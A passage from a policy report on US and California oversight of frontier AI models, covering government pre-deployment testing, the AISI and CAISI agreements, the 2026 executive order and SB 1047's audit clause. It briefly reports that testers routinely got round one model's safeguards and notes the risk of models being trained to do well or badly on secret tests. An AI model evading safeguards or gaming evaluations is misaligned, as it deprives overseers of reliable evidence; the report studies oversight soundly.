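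This looks like a missed opportunity, because the government can set conditions on what it buys without claiming new power over industry. Even Chilson thought the order was on its strongest legal ground where it dealt with the government's own use of AI. The administration could have required independent evaluations for large federal contracts. This would have covered only companies that wanted to sell to the government, and an agency buying an office assistant has little reason to ask whether its model could help design a pathogen. Still, it would have given outside evaluators paid work and some experience, both of which they lacked.

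### Officials and critics who wanted more

Some of the clearest arguments that self-reporting was not enough came from inside the administration. NTIA published its accountability report on 27 March 2024, less than five months after the order, drawing on more than 1,400 public comments. The report describes accountability as a chain in which developers disclose information, independent evaluators use it to test and audit the models, and the findings lead to consequences such as regulation or legal liability. By this account, the order's reporting duty covered only the first step, and developers had to disclose information only to the government.

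The report recommended that agencies require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems "as needed", using the authority some already had and new powers that others might need. For some of these models and systems, it called for evaluation both before and after release. Davidson was blunter, telling reporters that the government "ought to require independent audits of the highest risk AI systems", according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). His examples were systems that directly affect physical safety or health. That would clearly include a medical device but might not include a general-purpose chatbot, even one trained with enough computing power to fall under the order.

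NTIA dealt with frontier models more directly in July 2024, in a report on models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA's *Recommendations* advised the government to encourage audits of certain closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and to require those audits "where appropriate and where authority exists". Independent auditors or the government could carry them out. NTIA reasoned that the best closed models show what downloadable ones will be able to do later. Nobody can reliably recall a model's weights once its developer has released them, so officials need to learn about a dangerous ability while it exists only in closed models.

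Outside critics focused on what officials would be able to learn. In their comments on the bureau's proposed reporting rule, Palisade Research, IAPS and the Future of Life Institute asked for faster reports or for sources besides the company's official answers. All these proposals could have worked within a reporting system and would have left testing to the developers.

NTIA's July report went further than the order by calling for someone other than the developer to examine the model. It gave the example of the US AI Safety Institute's plan to test leading models before and after their release. But the report included the phrase "where authority exists", so it did not resolve the legal problem that the order had left open.

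## What did the US AI Safety Institute test, and what could it not demand?

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after the 2023 order, was responsible for asking developers for that permission. It was part of NIST, an agency that works on measurement and technical standards and does not license products or punish companies. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute's task was to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines. Congress had given it no power to make a developer hand over a model or to stop a release.

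The institute also had to hire staff quickly on a government budget. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, called NIST "reportedly underfunded" and noted that leading AI researchers at private companies could earn close to $1 million a year, far more than a public agency usually pays.

### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do, and normally neither side can enforce it in court. The two memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive each company's major new models before and after public release. They also provided for joint research on measuring models' abilities and risks and on reducing those risks. The institute planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements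 to the companies.

FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* pointed out that the agreements went further than the voluntary commitments of 2023, because government staff could now examine the models. But as Haven observed, the full agreements were not public, and the announcement did not mention any consequence for a company that ignored the institute's results. It also did not define which results would call for action. If the institute had found, a week before a launch, that a model could guide a novice through an attack on a hospital's computers, it could have told the developer and urged a delay, but the developer could have launched anyway.

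In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers had already made a similar pledge to the UK institute. According to Haven, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept it by June 2024, but it was uncertain whether OpenAI had let the British testers see a model before its release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico in April 2024 that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Part of the difficulty is practical, because the developer has to give outsiders secure access to its most valuable property, usually in the last busy weeks before a launch.

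### The national security memorandum

On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum directing federal agencies on AI. In it, the White House (2024) made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. Within 180 days, the institute had to pursue pre-release tests of at least two frontier models, "subject to private sector cooperation".

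The memorandum was more specific than the agreements about what to test for. The tests had to assess whether a model could help with offensive hacking, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. If the institute or another agency decided that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would pass the finding and any recommendations to the developer, but the memorandum provided for no stronger step.

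The October 2024 national security memorandum on AI required the institute to report to the president at least once a year. Each report had to summarise the institute's findings, say whether it had considered any safety measures necessary, and assess how well those measures had worked. The reports would have given officials a record of any developer that kept ignoring the institute's advice, even if the public never saw them.

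Other agencies had to build up classified testing, which was also voluntary for developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, was responsible for testing models for hacking risks. The Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, was responsible for nuclear and radiological risks. The department had to be able to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model and, where appropriate, test versions it had modified to perform better. Secrecy makes sense for this kind of test, since only people who know how a weapon works can tell whether a model's answer is right.

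### The two joint tests

By the time Biden signed the memorandum, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes had already tested one model together, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that came out on 22 October 2024. They published the results on 19 November in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Their second test was of OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December. They published those results on 18 December in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

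Both tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The institutes asked the models questions and also ran them as agents, giving each model a goal, a set of software tools and a limited number of steps. Experts watched some of the runs to see where a model got stuck. For o1, the US institute borrowed specialists from the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security.

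The testers compared each new model with models already on sale. For the upgraded Sonnet, these were its earlier version and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. For o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet. The comparison is useful because releasing a model that can do no more than its rivals adds little danger. But it can mislead if each model is slightly better than the last, because no single release will look like a big advance.

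The hacking tests were mostly "capture the flag" challenges, which require the model to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. The US institute used 40 public challenges from competitions. The UK institute used 47, of which 32 were private so that a model could not have seen the answers in its training data. The UK institute graded its challenges by the skill a person would need to solve them. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with no security background, and a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience.

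| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
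| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The hacking figures are the share of tasks the model solved at least once in ten attempts. In the machine-learning row, 0 percent means the model improved nothing and 100 percent means it matched the best human improvement.

The differences look more meaningful than they are. There were only 14 apprentice-level tasks in the Sonnet test, so 36 percent against 29 percent means five tasks against four. The usual formula for the standard error, the typical size of the error due to the choice of tasks, gives:

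√(p(1 − p) / N) = √(0.36 × 0.64 / 14) ≈ 0.13

That is 13 percentage points, nearly twice the gap. The upgraded Sonnet's own scores also rose between the two tests, from 32.5 to 35 percent on the public challenges and from 36 to 46 percent on the apprentice-level tasks (13 of them in the second test). Both institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

The table lists two scores for o1 because the institutes published both. In the full technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give 46 percent in the summary of the hacking tests and 36 percent in the detailed results. Six tasks out of 13 is 46 percent, and no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36 percent. The report also gives 36 percent as o1's score on apprentice-level tasks in finding software flaws, so perhaps somebody copied the wrong figure. The discrepancy matters little, but a second reader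 should catch this kind of mistake, and government testers can make it as easily as a company can.

On the 40 public challenges, o1 solved 34.5 percent on an average single attempt and 45 percent at least once in ten attempts. If every attempt at every task had had an independent 34.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would have solved almost 99 percent of the tasks. But o1 solved at least a dozen tasks every time and failed 22 every time, so extra attempts helped only with the remaining six or fewer.

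In biology, the US institute used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without software tools, the upgraded Sonnet scored well below human experts on every set of questions except one about reading tables. With tools, it beat the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. o1 showed a similar pattern. These results give some indication of whether a model would be a useful laboratory assistant, but the testers did not ask about biological weapons, which came first on the 2023 order's list of dangers. The UK institute ran its own biology tests and did not publish the results.

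The institutes also found that users could routinely get round the safeguards on the version of Sonnet they tested, as earlier research had found with other models. The o1 test did not cover safeguards.

### How much weight the results can bear

In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". They had access for a limited period, covered a narrow set of subjects and spent much less on each task than hiring a person to do it would have cost. They expected real users, who would have more time, to get more out of the model than the institutes did.

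The o1 results are harder still to interpret. The testers had an early version that lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public version. It also often made mistakes in using tools and formatting its answers, more than the public version did, so the testers adjusted their software to help it recover and reran all the tests. The UK institute concluded that it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's hacking ability. Most of the institute's tasks were at the two lowest skill levels, only two required an expert, and none required the skills of a government hacking team.

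A low score in these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model was harmless. A high score would have been much better evidence of danger, because a model cannot usually break into a practice system by accident. The same is true of most tests of dangerous abilities, which is one reason the time and access a developer allows matter so much.

### What the developers controlled

Critics of the arrangement had three main complaints, and the two tests bear out most of what they said.

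Only two of the sixteen companies behind the White House's voluntary commitments had agreements with the institute. Several of the others did not train frontier models, but Google and Meta did, and no testing agreement with the institute covered their models or those of xAI, which had not signed the commitments. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the early agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

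The institute could test a model without an agreement if the developer had published its weights. In October and November 2024, it ran a trial joint test with its British and Singaporean counterparts on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. NIST described this as a way to learn how to run tests together, and the institutes knowingly used some benchmarks that were too easy to show differences between strong models. The need for consent was a problem with closed models, which then included the most capable ones.

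Another complaint concerned the terms and timing of the tests. Because they were voluntary, a developer could decide when to hand over a model, which version to provide and how long the testers could keep it. OpenAI may have had no better version of o1 to offer when testing began, and nothing suggests that it deliberately supplied a faulty one. But the institute had no right to insist on the final version or to delay the launch while it tested one.

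The institute also had a reason to soften its findings, because it needed developers to invite it back for future tests. The published reports do not seem to have been softened, since the finding on Sonnet's safeguards was unflattering to Anthropic. Still, a developer that disliked a report could have declined further testing, and the institute would have had no recourse.

The institutes released long technical reports with methods, error bars and results for individual tasks, far more than the Commerce Department disclosed about the mandatory reports it received under the order. But the public saw the Sonnet results four weeks after the model's release and the o1 results 13 days after. Neither summary mentions any change that the developer made in response to the tests. OpenAI acknowledged the institutes' tests in its own safety report on o1 but left out the results.

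### What cooperation achieved

Defenders of the agreements can reply that these gave the government access that no law then provided. The 2023 order let officials demand documents but not the use of an unreleased model. Under the agreements, government scientists tested two frontier models before their release and gave the developers their findings in time to act on them. Clark said the collaboration would strengthen Anthropic's ability to identify and reduce risks. The companies had a practical reason to agree, because the government had access to experts in hacking and disease whom the companies would have struggled to hire.

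There is also a good case for starting with agreements and making rules later. Haven thought the agreements fell short on accountability but still saw them as a foundation for later rules. A government that has never tested a frontier model is poorly placed to write a law requiring such tests, and testers learn about problems like those with o1's tools by running tests.

All this is a fair defence of the institute, which did a lot with very little authority, but it is a less convincing case for relying on consent in the long run. The developers most willing to give officials access are probably not the ones that most need checking, and a company's willingness can change with its commercial position.

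### From the Safety Institute to CAISI

The testing agreements did not depend on the 2023 order and continued after its revocation. In 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the center kept testing models, although observers had expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI development, and that it published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download.

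On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to match the new administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allowed testing in classified facilities and let specialists from other agencies take part.

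This programme is much larger than the one Biden left behind. It covered five developers, so most of the leading American companies had agreed to some testing, although the announcement did not name Meta or Amazon. But the testing was still voluntary, and the announcement gave the number of evaluations but not their results.

CAISI had three heads in a few months, a problem for an agency that depends on the trust of the companies it tests. Axios reported that Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was pushed out as director after four days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head.

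### The 2026 order on "covered frontier models"

On 2 June 2026, amid growing alarm about AI and hacking, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which moved the centre of government testing towards the intelligence agencies. Ferren and Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, note that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos can find and exploit hidden flaws in real software. The 2024 tests had measured whether a model could match an apprentice on practice systems.

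The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. NIST's director has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI by name.

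The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", a select group given early use of it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. For example, a developer planning to give a model to some banks and power companies on 1 July could let the NSA have it from 1 June. Officials would help choose the banks and power companies, and the developer could release the model to the public later.

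An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Ferren, but the White House withdrew it over fears that American companies would lose ground to China. The signed version also says that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or any requirement for approval before release.

Biden's order made developers report their own test results but gave the government no right to use the models. Trump's order sets up a way for officials to use the models, but developers don't have to take part or report anything. It is also narrower, because its threshold concerns only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

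Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the House's bipartisan AI caucus, complained that companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Ferren expects the leading American developers to take part anyway, if only to head off stricter rules. That seems likely as long as stricter rules remain a credible threat. Nguyen thinks the scheme's success depends less on its legal wording than on whether both sides treat access as real collaboration, since at first only the companies that build the models can see dangerous new abilities.

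The administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service, which treats this as a separate approach from the order's voluntary assessments. Developers deciding whether to volunteer a model now have to consider that a worrying result might lead to more than advice. This could make them take the tests more seriously, or make them more reluctant to submit a model early.

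### How secret the new tests are

A White House official told reporters that the agencies had finished the framework by the August deadline, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) and The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The official would not say how the government would disclose results, which measures it would use or when the tests would begin. Later that month the NSA was still discussing model testing with developers (Bennet, 2026, *Tim Kosiba*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, had criticised the secrecy, and federal agencies were facing a lawsuit (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

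Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because publishing them could show hostile governments which attacks the NSA can detect and let developers train their models to do well or badly on the tests. But Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order keeps much more than the questions secret. It does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress, so outsiders cannot tell where the threshold lies or whether officials apply it consistently. Hickok also cites news that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. If CAISI complied, the public now learns less about government testing than it did in December 2024, although the government is doing far more of it.

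### Whether government testing counts as an audit

CAISI and the NSA are independent of developers in the obvious sense that developers do not own them or pay their staff. That is an advantage over many private evaluators.

In this report's terms, the joint tests of 2024 were external evaluations, and good ones for their time, rather than audits. An audit compares a developer's claims or conduct with a stated standard and ends in a formal opinion. The institutes measured what two models could do and expressly declined to judge whether the models were fit for release. They did not check whether Anthropic and OpenAI had described their own tests accurately or followed their own safety policies, and they had no right to see the records that would have shown this.

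The 2026 order comes a little closer, because it sets a threshold and has an official decide whether a model meets it. But the official decides only whether the model is strong enough at hacking to need special handling. A developer could mislead the public about its safety tests without affecting that decision.

The NSA also has its own interests. It belongs to the Defense Department, which is pursuing AI-assisted hacking operations. Ferren recounts that the department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but kept using its model. An auditor that was both a large customer of a company and in a public dispute with it would normally have to step aside.

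In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They have secure facilities and experience with classified work, and they do not take money from the developers they would assess. Agencies would keep the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors examine the security of cloud services that the government wants to buy. The centres would be well protected from pressure by developers but less so from pressure by the government, because they work under contract to the Defense Department and would be reviewing the judgements of the NSA, which is part of that department.

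## What audits would California's SB 1047 have required?

California's legislature tried to require the outside audits that the 2023 order left out. Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have made the developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year. The bill passed in late August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

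A state can pass its own safety laws for companies that do business there, wherever they train their models. Unlike the president, Wiener therefore did not have to find authority for an audit in the Defense Production Act of 1950.

### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to developers of "covered models". Until 2027, a model would have been covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the federal order, and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. The bill had no lower threshold for biological models.

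The cost condition would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. Suppose that a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 × 10^7

The run costs about $139 million at $2 an hour, and a slightly larger run at that price would be covered. At $1.40 an hour, it costs about $97 million, and the developer would not need an audit.

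From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the bill's thresholds for operations but not its cost thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, expected 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million by then. In that case, the agency could have exempted more models by raising the operations threshold, but lowering it would have brought in hardly any. A developer that trained a dangerous model for less than the cost threshold would not have needed an audit.

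### What the auditor had to examine

From 1 January 2026, section 22603(e) would have required an annual audit of the developer's compliance with the whole of section 22603, which contained the bill's main safety duties. The developer had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut down the copies it controlled;
- write a safety and security protocol before training, publish it with redactions, and follow it;
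- assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests;
- take reasonable care over safeguards, and not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- review its precautions every year, and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if committed by a person.

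The auditor would therefore have had to judge whether the developer had followed its own protocol and whether that protocol was good enough. Checking compliance would have been easy, because the bill required protocols to be objective and specific enough for a third party to do so readily. Judging the protocol itself would have been hard, because the developer chose its contents but had to take "reasonable care" in doing so. A developer could not have passed the audit just by following a weak protocol exactly.

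The auditor would have examined the developer's conduct, but the clause did not require the auditor to test the model. It gave the auditor access to "unredacted materials as necessary", which clearly covers documents and test records but may or may not cover the model itself. An auditor who doubted a result could have argued that repeating the test was necessary, and the developer's records would have explained how to do so. The developer could have replied that a model is not a "material". The state would probably have had to settle the question in regulations.

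The bill would have ended pure self-reporting, but it gave no state official a right to test a model before its release.

### Who could be an auditor

The clause would have required an "independent audit" by a third party that followed best practices for auditors. But the developer would have chosen and presumably paid the auditor, and the clause did not define independence. It did not, for example, bar a firm from auditing its own consulting client.

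The bill would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue binding rules on the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of audits. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. The board would have included one member from the AI industry and one from the open-source community, but no member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated.

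The agency would have had until 1 January 2027 to issue the rules, a year after the audits were due to start, so the first auditors might have had only "best practices" to guide them. The rules would also have had to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute. But NIST never finished its guidelines on the misuse of these models, so California would have had to write much of the standard itself.

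### The report and the penalties

The bill would have required the auditor's report to include a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply, any failures the auditor found, and any recommendations. The report would also have had to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real power. The lead auditor would have had to sign it.

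The developer would have had to publish the report and send a copy to the Attorney General. It could redact passages only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or other legally confidential information. The Attorney General could ask for the unredacted report, which the public could not obtain through a records request. The clause set no deadline for publication.

Under SB 1047, an auditor who knowingly misrepresented something important would have faced a fine even if nobody was harmed. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* puts the fine at $50,000 per violation, and the bill capped the total for related violations at $10 million. But a developer that never hired an auditor would have faced no fine unless its violation caused injury, death, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was then 10 percent of the cost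 of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for each later one.

The Attorney General could also have asked a court to order a developer to comply, though how easy this would have been is debatable. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin noted that California courts grant such orders only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, which is a high bar for a missing audit. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the power was still broad enough to invite overreach.

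The final text also contained two apparent drafting errors. It referred auditors to the subdivision on computing thresholds instead of the next one, on audit rules. The penalties section cited the paragraph on publishing reports, apparently instead of the ban on misrepresentation. Neither error looks fatal, since the agency's duty to write audit rules was clear and another phrase covered intentional violations by auditors.

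### One audit year

Imagine that Newsom had signed the bill, and that a developer planned to train a $200 million model in 2026.

In January the developer publishes its protocol and hires an auditor. In the protocol, the developer promises to give the model ten attempts at each task in a set of hacking tests, and not to release the model if it solves more than half of the tasks. Training starts in February and ends in June. The testers are short of time, so they allow one attempt per task. The model solves 20 percent of the tasks, and the developer releases it on 1 July.

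By the end of July the developer must send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement gives the outcome of the risk assessment and describes how the officer checked the company's compliance. The officer relies on the testers' summary, which gives the 20 percent figure but omits the number of attempts.

The auditor starts work in September. It compares the full protocol with the test logs and finds that the developer promised ten attempts and made one. It asks who approved the release and learns that the executive responsible for compliance never saw the logs. It reports a failure to follow the protocol and a weakness in internal controls. It recommends that the developer repeat the tests with ten attempts and give that executive the power to stop a release.

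The developer publishes the report in November without the details of the hacking tasks. By then, the model has been on sale for four months. The developer does not have to accept the recommendations, but it still has a legal duty to follow its protocol, and the signed report gives the Attorney General evidence that it did not. If the developer repeats the tests and the model solves 89 percent of the tasks, the developer will have to explain why the model is still on sale.

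The Attorney General could not have fined the developer for the missing attempts alone. But if a criminal had later used the model to shut down a hospital, the report could have become important evidence in court. The bill made the quality of a developer's protocol, and how faithfully the developer followed it, relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer that had read the auditor's warning and done nothing would have struggled to defend itself.

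The audit would have been less useful if the protocol had promised only one attempt. With no broken promise to report, the auditor would have had to argue that one attempt was less than reasonable care, perhaps by pointing to rival developers that allowed ten. If the testers had made ten attempts but deleted nine from the logs, the auditor might have missed the deletion. The bill's whistleblower protections would have helped here by barring the company from retaliating against an employee who told the Attorney General.

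### How the audit clause changed

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten amendments to the bill between March and August 2024. Early versions relied mainly on developers to certify their own compliance each year. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed the certificates, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis.

The largest change to the audit came in June, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted that the existing text made the accreditation of auditors "optional" and proposed making outside audits compulsory from 2028. Developers would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using a covered model commercially or releasing it.

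| | Text of 5 June 2024 | Committee amendments of June 2024 | Final text of August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Only "as appropriate" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Start | No date | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2026 |
| Needed before release? | No | Yes, as a certificate of compliance | No; audits were annual |
| Who set the terms for auditors | Frontier Model Division, through optional accreditation | Frontier Model Division, through accreditation, under a new board | Government Operations Agency, through binding rules approved by the board |
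| Who received the results | No set recipient | Frontier Model Division, with the developer's own certification | The public, with redactions, and the Attorney General |

Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at a hearing on 18 June. He also said there that developers "don't have to get permission from the government" to build or release models, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). This was true only in the narrow sense that a private auditor would have issued the certificate. The state would have chosen which auditors could issue one, and releasing a model without one would have been illegal, so the requirement would have been quite close to a licence.

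The requirement did not last. In July the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) listed the auditor's certification among a developer's annual responsibilities, separately from the steps required before release. In August Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, which critics had called excessive bureaucracy, and gave its most important tasks to the Government Operations Agency. Calvin adds that the agency's rules would be binding, unlike the division's guidance for auditors.

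The final clause was therefore stricter with auditors and easier on developers. It started two years earlier and let the public read most of each report. The main loss was the check before release, since an auditor could now find a serious failure only after millions of people had started using the model. But a compulsory certificate would have given a few inexperienced audit firms the power to hold up every major release, and some of them might have approved models too readily to avoid a dispute with a client.

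### What supporters and critics said about audits

Wiener's best argument for outside checks was that developers' incentives could change. He told the June hearing that the large developers had already promised to test their models, but that good policy meant "not just trusting that they'll do it". Nobody knew, he said, who would run these companies in five years or what pressure they would face to make a profit.

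His allies saw the audit mainly as part of a system of public disclosure. For thezvi, the bill's main effect would have been to let outsiders examine developers' plans and test results and press for improvements, with an annual audit as support. Calvin added that audits would help ensure companies used redactions appropriately. This would be useful because an auditor with the full text could tell whether a redaction in a published protocol hid an embarrassing test result or instructions for making a pathogen, which a public reader could not.

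Anthropic gave the most detailed criticism of the clause. Its first letter, sent to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee on 23 July (Anthropic, 2024), did not mention audits. In it, Anthropic asked legislators to abolish the Frontier Model Division and let companies decide what to put in their protocols. Until a catastrophe happened or was imminent, the state would only make sure that companies had a protocol, followed it and told the truth about it. An audit could have fitted this plan well, since much of an auditor's job is checking whether a company tells the truth.

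In its August letter to Newsom, Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it was not certain. It accepted that developers would have to undergo audits but would not have to adopt the recommendations. It worried that the agency could issue binding requirements for auditors, who would then measure compliance with everything in the section, including the vague duty of reasonable care. The agency's guidance to developers was officially voluntary, but auditors might have made it compulsory in practice by marking down companies that ignored it.

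This concern is reasonable because courts usually judge reasonable care after an accident, when they know what went wrong. An auditor would have had to judge it in advance, in a field with few settled practices. But the bill helped somewhat by listing factors to consider, such as how a developer's protocol compared with its rivals'. Leaving reasonable care out of the audit would have created a worse problem, since developers could then have passed by promising very little. Anthropic itself thought that good implementation could produce clear standards and a well-functioning audit industry, and it named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable.

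OpenAI opposed the bill in August. In a letter to Wiener, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, and that a state law could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any provision of the bill. The letter is therefore evidence of OpenAI's view on who should regulate, rather than of a particular objection to audits.

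Business groups also focused on other parts of the bill. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce told the June hearing that the amended version still had arbitrary thresholds, severe penalties and unworkable duties, and that developers would be liable for other people's misuse of their models. She did not single out the audit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it was premature and would duplicate federal efforts. No federal rule required an audit, so the duplication objection does not apply to the audit clause. The objection that the bill was premature is stronger, given how few people were qualified to carry out the audits.

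There was little evidence about what the audits would cost. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities and takes no position on legislation, told the hearing that the relevant safety tests took a few weeks. They cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, less than a tenth of the price of a $100 million training run. These figures were for testing, so the audit would have been an extra expense. An audit mostly involving reading records and interviewing staff would probably have cost less than the tests.

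Open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download and change, objected mostly to the shutdown requirement and to liability for what other people did with their models. Legislators responded by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. They also exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, so a university group adapting a downloaded model would not have needed an auditor.

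A company that released a covered model's weights would still have needed an audit, and it could have been harder to pass. The company's protocol would have had to explain how it tested for dangerous changes that users might make, such as removing the safeguards. The auditor could have checked whether the company had tried removing the safeguards itself before release, though not what users did with the model afterward. This is a fair requirement, since a developer cannot take back a model once its weights are released.

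### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted regulation based on evidence of what AI systems could do. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not rule out a state law.

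Newsom did not cite the audit requirement among his reasons for the veto. His objection to the bill's thresholds affected it indirectly, because developers would have been audited only if their models met those thresholds. The objection is sound for cheap biological models, which the bill left out and the federal order had tried to include. It is a weaker reason for leaving the largest models unaudited, since a legislature can add smaller models to a law later. His complaint that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings also fits general-purpose models badly. The same model may draft emails for one customer and look for flaws in a power company's software for another, and its developer cannot know all its uses in advance.

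Newsom then convened a group of academics and industry experts, which endorsed a "trust but verify" approach, according to Anthropic's statement supporting Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it now saw in SB 1047. That phrase does not fit SB 1047's audit clause very well, because the auditor would have worked largely from a protocol that the developer had written.

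## Which US state laws now require audits?

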